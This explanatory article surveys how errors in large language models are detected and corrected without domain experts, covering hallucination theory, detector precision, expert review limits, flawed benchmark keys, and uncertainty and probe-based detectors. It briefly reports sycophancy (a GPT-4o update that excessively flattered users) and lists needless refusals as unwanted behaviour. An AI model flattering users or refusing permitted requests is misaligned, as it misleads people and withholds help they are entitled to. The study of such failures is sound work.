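# Automated detection and correction of errors in large language models without reliance on domain experts

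## What counts as an error in a language model, and what does it take to repair one?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage a user gives it. Chatbots, coding assistants and search summaries run on such models, and all of them sometimes give wrong answers. Usually, someone who knows the subject spots the mistake and supplies the right answer, which the developers use to change the product. Automated error detection and correction is the attempt to have machines find wrong outputs, replace them or change the model behind them, and check that the change worked, without consulting a domain expert about each case. A domain expert is someone whose training in a field lets them recognise errors a layperson would miss, as a pharmacist would notice a dose ten times too high in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

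An error here means an output that is false, unsupported, wrongly reasoned or contrary to the behaviour the developers specified. Detecting each of these four kinds requires different evidence.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the user's question into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, a survey of attempts to explain what goes on inside these models, write the effect of one layer on one token as

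x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l−1) is the list from the layer below. The term a(l) comes from an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and m(l) comes from a feed-forward component, which behaves somewhat like a store of learned associations. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

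A developer who finds a bug in ordinary software can fix it in the source code, but a language model has no line of code that holds a particular fact. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that developers do not know which of a model's billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to change. He gave the example of updating a model after Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. If the adjustment is too small, the model gives the new name only for one exact wording of the question, and if it is too large, the model may also name Sunak as the prime minister of India.

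Nor does a wrong answer have to come from a wrong sentence in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that models make errors even after training on text that contains none. Their proof compares two tasks. One is producing valid statements. The other is sorting statements into valid and invalid, given an even mixture of the two. Any language model can do the sorting after a fashion: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The error rates on the two tasks then obey

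(rate of errors produced) ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements that sound plausible, and δ measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For birthdays both corrections are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A birthday also follows no pattern, so nobody can sort true dates from false ones without having seen them, and the model must therefore produce false ones. In a simplified setting the authors derive a striking special case: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries, which turn up again and again, give it little trouble.

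The result applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. Later stages lower the error rate, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this by giving "I don't know" no credit. The result implies that some errors come from missing information alone, with no faulty component to fix. Whoever repairs the model then has to get that information from elsewhere.

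### Four kinds of error

A wrong date of birth is a clear example of a factual error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the true date is in autumn.

They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials the same model answered "2" or "3", though the word has only one. This is a reasoning error. Looking something up would not have helped, because the word was in the question. The experiments in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) isolated another kind of reasoning error, in which models took a shortcut to a wrong conclusion even though their answers to separate questions, asked without any documents to consult, had shown that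 they knew the relevant facts. A model can also write out a sound chain of steps and then state a conclusion that does not follow from it.

An unsupported claim is a separate kind of error because it may be true. For example, a model summarising a report might add a date that the report does not contain. The date could be right, but the reader has no grounds for believing it. Researchers often call both unsupported claims and plain falsehoods "hallucinations", but they disagree on how to subdivide them. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* follows a scheme in which an "extrinsic" hallucination is content that the source neither confirms nor refutes, while Kalai and colleagues use the term for content that contradicts the training data or the outside world. Readers comparing detection rates across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

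The last kind of error, unwanted behaviour, may involve no false statement. Examples include insults, flattery and needless refusals. What counts as unwanted depends on what the developers specified, so these errors cannot be identified by checking a factual reference such as an encyclopedia.

### From one bad answer to a pattern

Any of the four can occur once or recur across many related inputs. A recurring error is a systematic failure, which a person reading answers one at a time can miss. For example, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI acknowledged in *Where the goblins came from* that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. It identified the pattern after a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in an analysis of the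 chatbot's verbal habits. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026).

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from its training. OpenAI had offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal meant to identify good answers in that style inadvertently favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Editing individual answers would not have revealed the problem with the reward signal.

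### The four stages of repair

Repair has four stages. Detection means deciding that an output is wrong or probably wrong. Characterisation means working out what kind of mistake it is, how far it extends and, if possible, where it comes from. Correction means replacing the output or changing the model. Verification means confirming that the error is gone and that the change has broken nothing else.

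Traditionally, an expert contributes at every stage. For example, a pharmacist flags a wrong dose, diagnoses the error as a decimal point one place too far to the right, and writes down the correct figure. After the developers make a fix, she asks the model about other drugs and doses to judge whether it worked. Automating one of these tasks does not automate the rest, and claims about "self-correcting" systems often concern only one or two of them.

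*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to characterise errors in about 7,000 wrong answers, sampled from 83 models on 35 datasets. For each one, the analyst model received the question, any available reference answer (the answer that counts as right in scoring) and, where possible, correct answers by other models. It listed the steps a correct solution needs, identified the first major mistake and gave it a short label. Further rounds merged the labels into 17 categories. The most common was faulty logic, followed by leaving out something the question required; factual error came eleventh. That ranking depends on the choice of datasets, which leaned towards tasks where models explain themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often models get bare facts wrong. The analysis does show how much information a score leaves out, since one wrong number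 can come from a misread question, a slip in arithmetic or a defect in the test itself. No expert diagnosed the failures, but the benchmarks had already marked the answers as wrong, so the method does not itself detect errors.

In April 2025, OpenAI's checks failed to stop an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, particularly towards users who voiced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the automatic evaluations had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway, then withdrew it, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised changes to training and to the standing instructions the model receives. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and the experts' warning was vague.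 They noticed a change in tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

### Correcting the output, correcting the model

Correction can target a single output or the model itself. Output-level correction replaces a wrong answer but leaves the model unchanged, so the same question may produce the same mistake again. Model-level correction changes what the model produces from then on. Developers can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, or by model editing, which is a small, direct change meant to alter one fact or behaviour. Mitchell described a variant that leaves the original parameters unchanged and stores corrections in a separate "notebook" for use when the topic comes up. This counts as model-level correction because the notebook persists across conversations.

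OpenAI needed both approaches for the goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so, as Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports, the company also added an instruction to that model's prompt to curb the goblins. Such an instruction suppresses the symptom in each answer but leaves the learned tendency in the parameters. Changing the model is riskier than correcting a single output, because a mistake can spoil other answers, including answers to questions that nobody thought to test.

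*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, an early survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), describes automated correction in terms of a model, a critic and a refiner, which it compares to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. The model produces an output from an input. The critic takes both and returns feedback, which may be a score or a paragraph of comments. The refiner uses the input, output and feedback to produce a revised output, or uses the feedback to retrain the model. In the simplest form of self-correction, one language model plays all three roles. The critic can also be an outside tool. For example, when a program fails to run, the model can use the interpreter's error message as feedback to rewrite the code.

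Pan and colleagues sorted dozens of systems by what they correct, where the feedback comes from, what form it takes, when it arrives and how the system uses it. They also distinguish between correction during training, while the model writes an answer, and after the answer is complete. Only correction during training changes the model, and they list obstacles to it: outsiders cannot retrain a closed commercial model, the feedback may not exist yet during training, and it must take a form that training can optimise, such as a number.

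None of the three parties has the job of confirming that the revised output is better, and the survey notes the lack of any thorough comparison of how well the strategies work. It also describes an early study by Olausson and colleagues, in which models repairing their own programs made substantial gains only when the feedback came from expert programmers or from GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Today's models are far stronger, so that threshold is out of date, but the study identified the critic's feedback as the bottleneck. Pan and colleagues observe that most reasoning tasks have no good reference against which to check an output.

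### How good does a detector have to be?

Three quantities describe a detector's performance. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that fall on answers that really are wrong. With base rate b, recall r, and f for the share of right answers that the detector flags by mistake,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

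Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the right ones. The detector flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. That makes 135 flagged answers, or 13.5% of the total, and only 40 of those flags (about 30%) are correct.

That seems like a poor return from a detector with 80% recall. It happens because right answers outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. With the same detector, a much larger share of alarms would be correct where wrong answers are more common. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate above three quarters, as Kalai and colleagues note. In the table, only the share of wrong answers changes, while the detector stays the same.

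| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | about 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | about 30% |
| 750 | 600 | 25 | 96% |

A real detector would probably be less consistent, because questions the model gets wrong may also be hard for the detector. Still, precision is of little use without the base rate, and overall accuracy is even less useful. In the 5% case, the detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

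Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged answer. It works well for a pharmacist, who reads 135 answers instead of 1,000 and misses ten errors. An automatic system that rewrites every flagged answer risks damaging 95 right answers to fix 40 wrong ones. Language models that act as checkers both flag errors that do not exist and miss ones that do, which are two of the 17 categories that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found.

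These calculations require knowing which 50 answers were wrong. On a benchmark, people can check the answers against a key that people wrote or approved. A model in daily use answers questions that have no key, so if no expert supplies the right answers, they must come from another source.

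## Why does repair fail to scale when experts have to find the errors?

Before chatbots, researchers often repaired language software by having people inspect explanations of its decisions. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys this practice, which has three steps. First, software produces an explanation of a trained model's behaviour, such as a score for how much each word of the input influenced a decision. Next, a person marks whatever looks wrong. Finally, developers use those marks to change the training data, the training process or the model's parameters.

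In a 2016 experiment, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues worked on a program that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. The program could score well on the training posts by relying on words that had nothing to do with the topic but happened to predict it. The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them the word scores for ten posts. The workers picked out words that should not have mattered, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the program. They did this three times, and the program sorted new posts more accurately after each round.

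Most people can tell without special training that a stray word is unrelated to a post's topic. Errors are harder to identify when the model handles medical records, because developers rarely know enough medicine to give useful feedback and may have to ask doctors. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also describe a trade-off in how a model is explained to reviewers. Reviewing an explanation of every decision takes a great deal of effort, while a summary of the whole model can hide the less obvious faults.

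Most of the 15 studies in the survey dealt with text classification, and only two used pre-trained language models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Usable XAI* that a chatbot can word its answer in endless ways, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of labels. They add that human oversight brings substantial costs and makes debugging hard to scale. A bigger budget would solve only some of the problems that follow.

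### Too many answers to read

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, collected 28.8 million paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. As part of an automated search for gaps in models' knowledge, they had a language model write 25 questions for each paragraph they tested. Covering every paragraph at that rate would take 720 million questions. Suppose that an expert needs two minutes to judge each answer, which is an assumption and probably a generous one. Then

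720 million × 2 minutes = 1.44 billion minutes = 24 million hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about 12,000 working years. A thousand experts would need twelve years, and by then the developers would have replaced the model several times. Each new model gives new answers, so the experts would have to start reading again. Their reading also wouldn't cover everything, since Wikipedia doesn't show what a good answer to a personal medical question looks like.

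People using chatbots generate text even faster. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports billions of health messages a week. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026. If "billions" means only two billion, those reviews equal about 0.035% of one week's health messages.

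Developers can estimate how often a model is wrong by checking a random sample of its answers. If 5% of all its answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to track progress, but it doesn't help users who receive wrong answers outside the sample.

Volume is a problem mostly because of the cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the Wikipedia review would cost $2.4 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that if they thought it worthwhile and could find enough experts.

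### The price of each error found

As models improve, experts need more time to find each error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, an expert who spends two minutes on each answer finds an error about every 40 minutes. Errors can be much rarer than that. Before OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for medical professionals in 2026, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That leaves about 28 faulty responses, or one in 250. A doctor reviewing them at the same pace would find one about every eight hours.

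Experts' time also runs short in smaller projects. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The team wanted to record real consultations with teaching experts, but recording would have discouraged faculty and damaged the trust those consultations depend on. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little usable text. The team then built a simulated instructor and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer its questions, which produced just over 130 dialogues.

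The real dialogues were still too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so the team generated 1,000 artificial ones modelled on them. It did not have time to check these directly before training on them. The team later asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, which meant reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied and justifying a score. This was so tedious that the developers took over the task.

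This team's difficulties show what tends to happen when experts are scarce, but they don't prove that expert review must fail, since a large company could hire more people. The developers kept replacing expert work with methods that needed less of the experts' time, and at one point they used training data that no expert had read. The experts' most lasting contribution was to the scoring criteria, which they revised with the developers in three 90-minute workshops. An automated judge then applied those criteria to far more answers than the experts could have read.

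### Errors that almost nobody meets

Random sampling works badly for rare errors. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 answers, reviewers need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person. The reviewers would also have to recognise the mistake when they saw it.

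Expert-reviewed collections also contain few cases from unusual areas. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good response, and the automatic scoring is checked against a separate set of physicians' judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used a language model to sort those judgements by specialty in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, and found 6,011 cases in family medicine but only 44 in vascular surgery. A developer can learn little from 44 cases about how a model might mislead someone with a damaged artery.

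Developers can search for errors deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear. About a third of the conversations in HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. This finds more errors per hour than reading conversations at random, but doctors can only test for weaknesses they think of. Developers can pay for more attempts, but that doesn't help doctors work out which unusual question to ask next, so researchers have turned to automated search.

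### When experts disagree

Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as an error. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a particular criterion. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Agreement on more than three quarters of cases may sound respectable. But the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would agree on

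0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases. The physicians agreed on 77.5%, which is better than chance by a modest margin.

It would be convenient if a few strict or careless doctors caused the trouble, since a developer could replace them. They didn't. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The physicians mostly agreed on very good and very bad responses and split on the middling ones. (Some of that pattern is built in, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same physicians' votes.)

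The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording, but they hardly changed when the medical question itself had no settled answer. This is encouraging, because test designers can add missing facts to a scenario. However, such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the particular case in ways that neither the wording nor the specialty predicted.

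Paying for more graders would make the average verdict steadier, but it would solve only part of this problem. If two pharmacists disagree about whether a warning is adequate, a third who breaks the tie only adds another opinion. A model trained on the majority view will learn that view, whether or not it is right.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even when experts agree on an answer, the one they write down can be wrong. MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and named the result MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions did, including one whose official answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent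 outbreaks of Ebola.

Experts did not cause most of these errors. Students had helped to gather the questions from free online sources, and software had sometimes split a question in the wrong place or lost one of the options. Other faults were harder to settle, such as the many law questions that assumed American law without mentioning it. The rechecking also involved judgement. Annotators' agreement on whether a question was faulty, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology.

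These mistakes affected which model looked best. In virology, a version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th among the models compared when scored on all the questions, but tied for first when scored only on those without mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of what specialists can do, because specialists wrote its 2,500 questions to be hard for the strongest models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted the question eight times. Another group of experts then weighed the results. If a question looked faulty but repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and another expert panel chose between the corrections or combined them.

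After all this, only 668 questions, about a quarter of the exam, passed unchanged, while 1,143 needed changes and 689 remained unsettled. Some of the changes repaired unclear wording or missing conditions, so not all 1,143 original answers were wrong. The auditors also confined their repairs to fields where people can check answers reliably, so some of the 689 come from subjects they didn't try to repair.

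*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also found errors in a smaller check of the exam. Of the 99 physics questions it examined closely, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about material fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

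Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that gets 30% of the questions wrong will have about 335 answers marked wrong, of which about 35, roughly one in ten, are actually right. A model that gets only 2% wrong will have about 69 answers marked wrong, of which about 49 are right. (This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's and never match them.) Fine-tuning the better model on the key's answers to those 69 questions would mostly train it to give wrong answers.

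Paying for a second review helps, because it finds many of the faults, and models can suggest where to look. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers reviewed the test questions that no model, or only one, had answered "correctly". They found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high-school statistics exam, so the models were already good enough to help experts find their own mistakes.

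### Models that outscore their checkers

The hardest limit comes when a model does a task better than the people who check it. Doctors could still improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models in tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By the time HealthBench came out in 2025, the company's newer models were outscoring answers physicians wrote themselves.

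The gap between models and physicians is now clearer. The Decoder reported that on HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In a later comparison by OpenAI, one group of physicians wrote answers under similar conditions, and a separate panel compared them with answers from several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information.

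OpenAI designed and ran these tests and sells the product that did best, so its results need independent confirmation. The tests also measure how well doctors write answers, not how well they find faults in someone else's. A doctor who would have written a less complete answer than the chatbot may still notice that it recommended a dangerous dose. Physicians set the standard that the models had to meet in all of these tests.

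The results are stronger evidence against the traditional method's use of experts to write correct answers for the model to learn than against its use of experts to detect errors. If the experts' answers are on average worse than the model's, training on them could do harm. Expert detection becomes unreliable only when mistakes are too subtle for any available expert to see. Hiring more experts of the same ability wouldn't help much then, and no one can easily measure how often such mistakes occur.

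### What experts see and what they miss

There is good evidence that experts still notice faults that developers don't. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that answered questions about scientific papers, and two scientists tested it on their own papers. The scientists and one of the system's developers then labelled the faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 labels they used, 20 were used by both sides, 14 only by the developer and 15 only by the scientists.

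In one case, the system described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The expert saw that it had omitted the main test, which produced most of the lessons learned, and also labelled the fault as an error of chronology. In another answer, the system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" when it meant "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of noise in helicopters. It then built a plausible explanation around the mistake, which a reader without the right background would have had little reason to doubt.

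The count of 15 makes the experts' advantage look somewhat larger than it was. Some of their labels were compliments, such as "complete", and a different label doesn't always mean the developer missed the problem. In the microphone example, both people noticed that something was missing, but the expert could say what it was. The system also ran on Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so the kinds of fault are more informative than their number.

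The study's second phase showed that experts can miss errors even in answers about their own papers. Ten more scientists read such answers, at first with no guidance. Only one noticed invented details in a citation, after spotting a mistake in his or her own name. The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of possible errors, and many more found invented citation details. The paper's table gives eight, although its text names five. Some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time.

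Someone who knows no aeroacoustics can check whether a cited article exists, and a program can do it faster. Noticing that an answer omits a paper's main point takes more knowledge, and eight of the ten scientists noticed this without the checklist.

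## Can a model's own uncertainty and internal states reveal its errors?

Researchers have built error detectors that use a model's token probabilities, its internal activations, or its answers when asked the same question again. None of these detectors needs a reference answer during use, but some need thousands beforehand, which matters when the goal is to avoid relying on experts.

Most papers score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means a developer can't tell from a good AUROC how many alarms will be correct in daily use.

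### Asking the same question again

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so we can tell without knowing the true date that at least two were wrong.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) uses this kind of disagreement to detect errors. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and measures how much they contradict the first one. The idea is that a model's answers agree more often when the model has the relevant knowledge (summarised in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

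Two answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "Paris" and "It's the French capital" do. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, therefore compares meanings. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, a second model tests whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. The share of answers in a cluster is its probability p, and the score is

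H = −Σ p log p

Suppose that ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, about 2.30, and ten that agree would give 0.

Ten identical wrong answers also give 0, so an error that the model repeats every time goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only a subset of hallucinations, which they called confabulations. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors outside that subset. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models,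 while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of errors.

One remedy is to sample answers to paraphrases of each question. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* and reported better detection than strong competing methods on two question-answering datasets. Paraphrasing could expose an answer that depends on the exact wording, but it seems less likely to help with a misconception that the model repeats however the user asks.

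### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right at each confidence level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

To find errors, a developer needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and attaches "70%" to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Another model might attach 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. That is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 98.5% would catch every error. Once scores separate right answers from wrong ones, calibration helps the developer decide how much risk a given score represents.

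Stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, at least in small models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.69, depending on the model and the type of task. On the smallest model it averaged 0.58, while three methods that compared repeated samples averaged 0.68 or 0.69. Larger models may state their confidence more accurately, but these results can't show whether they do.

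Token probabilities carry more information, although companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal them. A common summary is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the n tokens it wrote. High perplexity means that the model wrote words to which it had given low probabilities. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, perplexity scored 0.67 to 0.76 on question answering and beat semantic entropy, which scored 0.59 to 0.66, on all four models. This is surprising, since semantic entropy requires several extra answers per question. The researchers drew only five, and five answers can split into clusters in just seven ways, so a score based on cluster sizes would have been coarse.

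*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average and the peak of a model's uncertainty over each next token into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the paper found this score statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample many answers, although it needs only one and therefore less computation. Errors in longer texts are harder to detect this way, because a model can be uncertain about how to phrase a sentence but not about the fact in it.

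### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of internal numbers at one layer for one token, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save h each time and mark each answer as right or wrong. They then adjust w and b until p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The trained probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes h anyway.

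Training a probe to detect errors requires answers already marked right or wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used addition, which a computer can mark. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. Gemma gets about 99% of such sums right, so they built a balanced set of 800 that contained many more mistakes than usual. The probes predicted only the hundreds digit, which was wrong in all but one of the model's 3,329 mistakes on a larger set of sums.

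Sun and colleagues trained some probes to predict the digit Gemma was about to write, and others to predict the digit of the true sum. Both kinds were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. Plain linear regression failed, apparently because the activations for different digits lie roughly around a circle. One successful design projected the activations onto a plane and converted the angle θ into a digit, 10θ/2π. If the predicted output digit differs from the predicted true digit, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most detectors built on this idea, or trained directly to predict mistakes, were more than 90% accurate on the balanced set, and some approached 95%.

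The researchers tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes trained at an early layer recovered the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could add, it should have found the sum there too, but the sum became readable only in later layers. The researchers' cautious interpretation is that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model may fail to turn into output.

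Without retraining, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on addition steps inside word problems that Gemma solved in a fixed format. The best detector was 72% accurate when Gemma reasoned in free text. These figures come from sets with about as many wrong steps as right ones. Gemma is wrong on about 1% of ordinary sums, so a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would give about five false alarms for every error it caught.

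Sun and colleagues then used a detector to trigger corrections. It checked 685 steps from word problems and flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were correct. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The best of five messages fixed 21 of the 178 errors, or 11.8%, and the worst fixed 6.2%. With four of the messages, the model kept all 22 correct steps, and with the fifth it changed one.

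The procedure fixed less than 11.8% of all errors, because that figure excludes errors the detector missed. It did no damage in 22 cases, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, since the result is consistent with a true damage rate of up to about 13%. Most of the flags were correct, but Gemma usually failed to use them.

### Fabricated names, dates and citations

In most subjects, answers are harder for a computer to check than they are in addition. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Its verdicts served as labels for training probes on about 25,000 answers from several models. This procedure needs no domain expert, but it makes mistakes. One person who rechecked 50 details agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a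 test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

The probes still did much better than the uncertainty signals. On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. A stronger version, with small trained additions to the model's layers, reached 0.90. It caught 72% of fabricated details while flagging 10% of genuine ones. Performance was about the same on medical conversations excluded from training. The probes also transferred to mathematics, with an AUROC of at least 0.86, even though mathematical reasoning contains few names or dates to check.

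An answer with 40 genuine details would set off four false alarms on average at that threshold. Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. When it reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers, and they judged the method not yet reliable enough for real products. They also point out that many false statements assert a wrong relation between real things. For example, a model can attribute a real discovery to the wrong real scientist without inventing either name.

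### Moving to unfamiliar material

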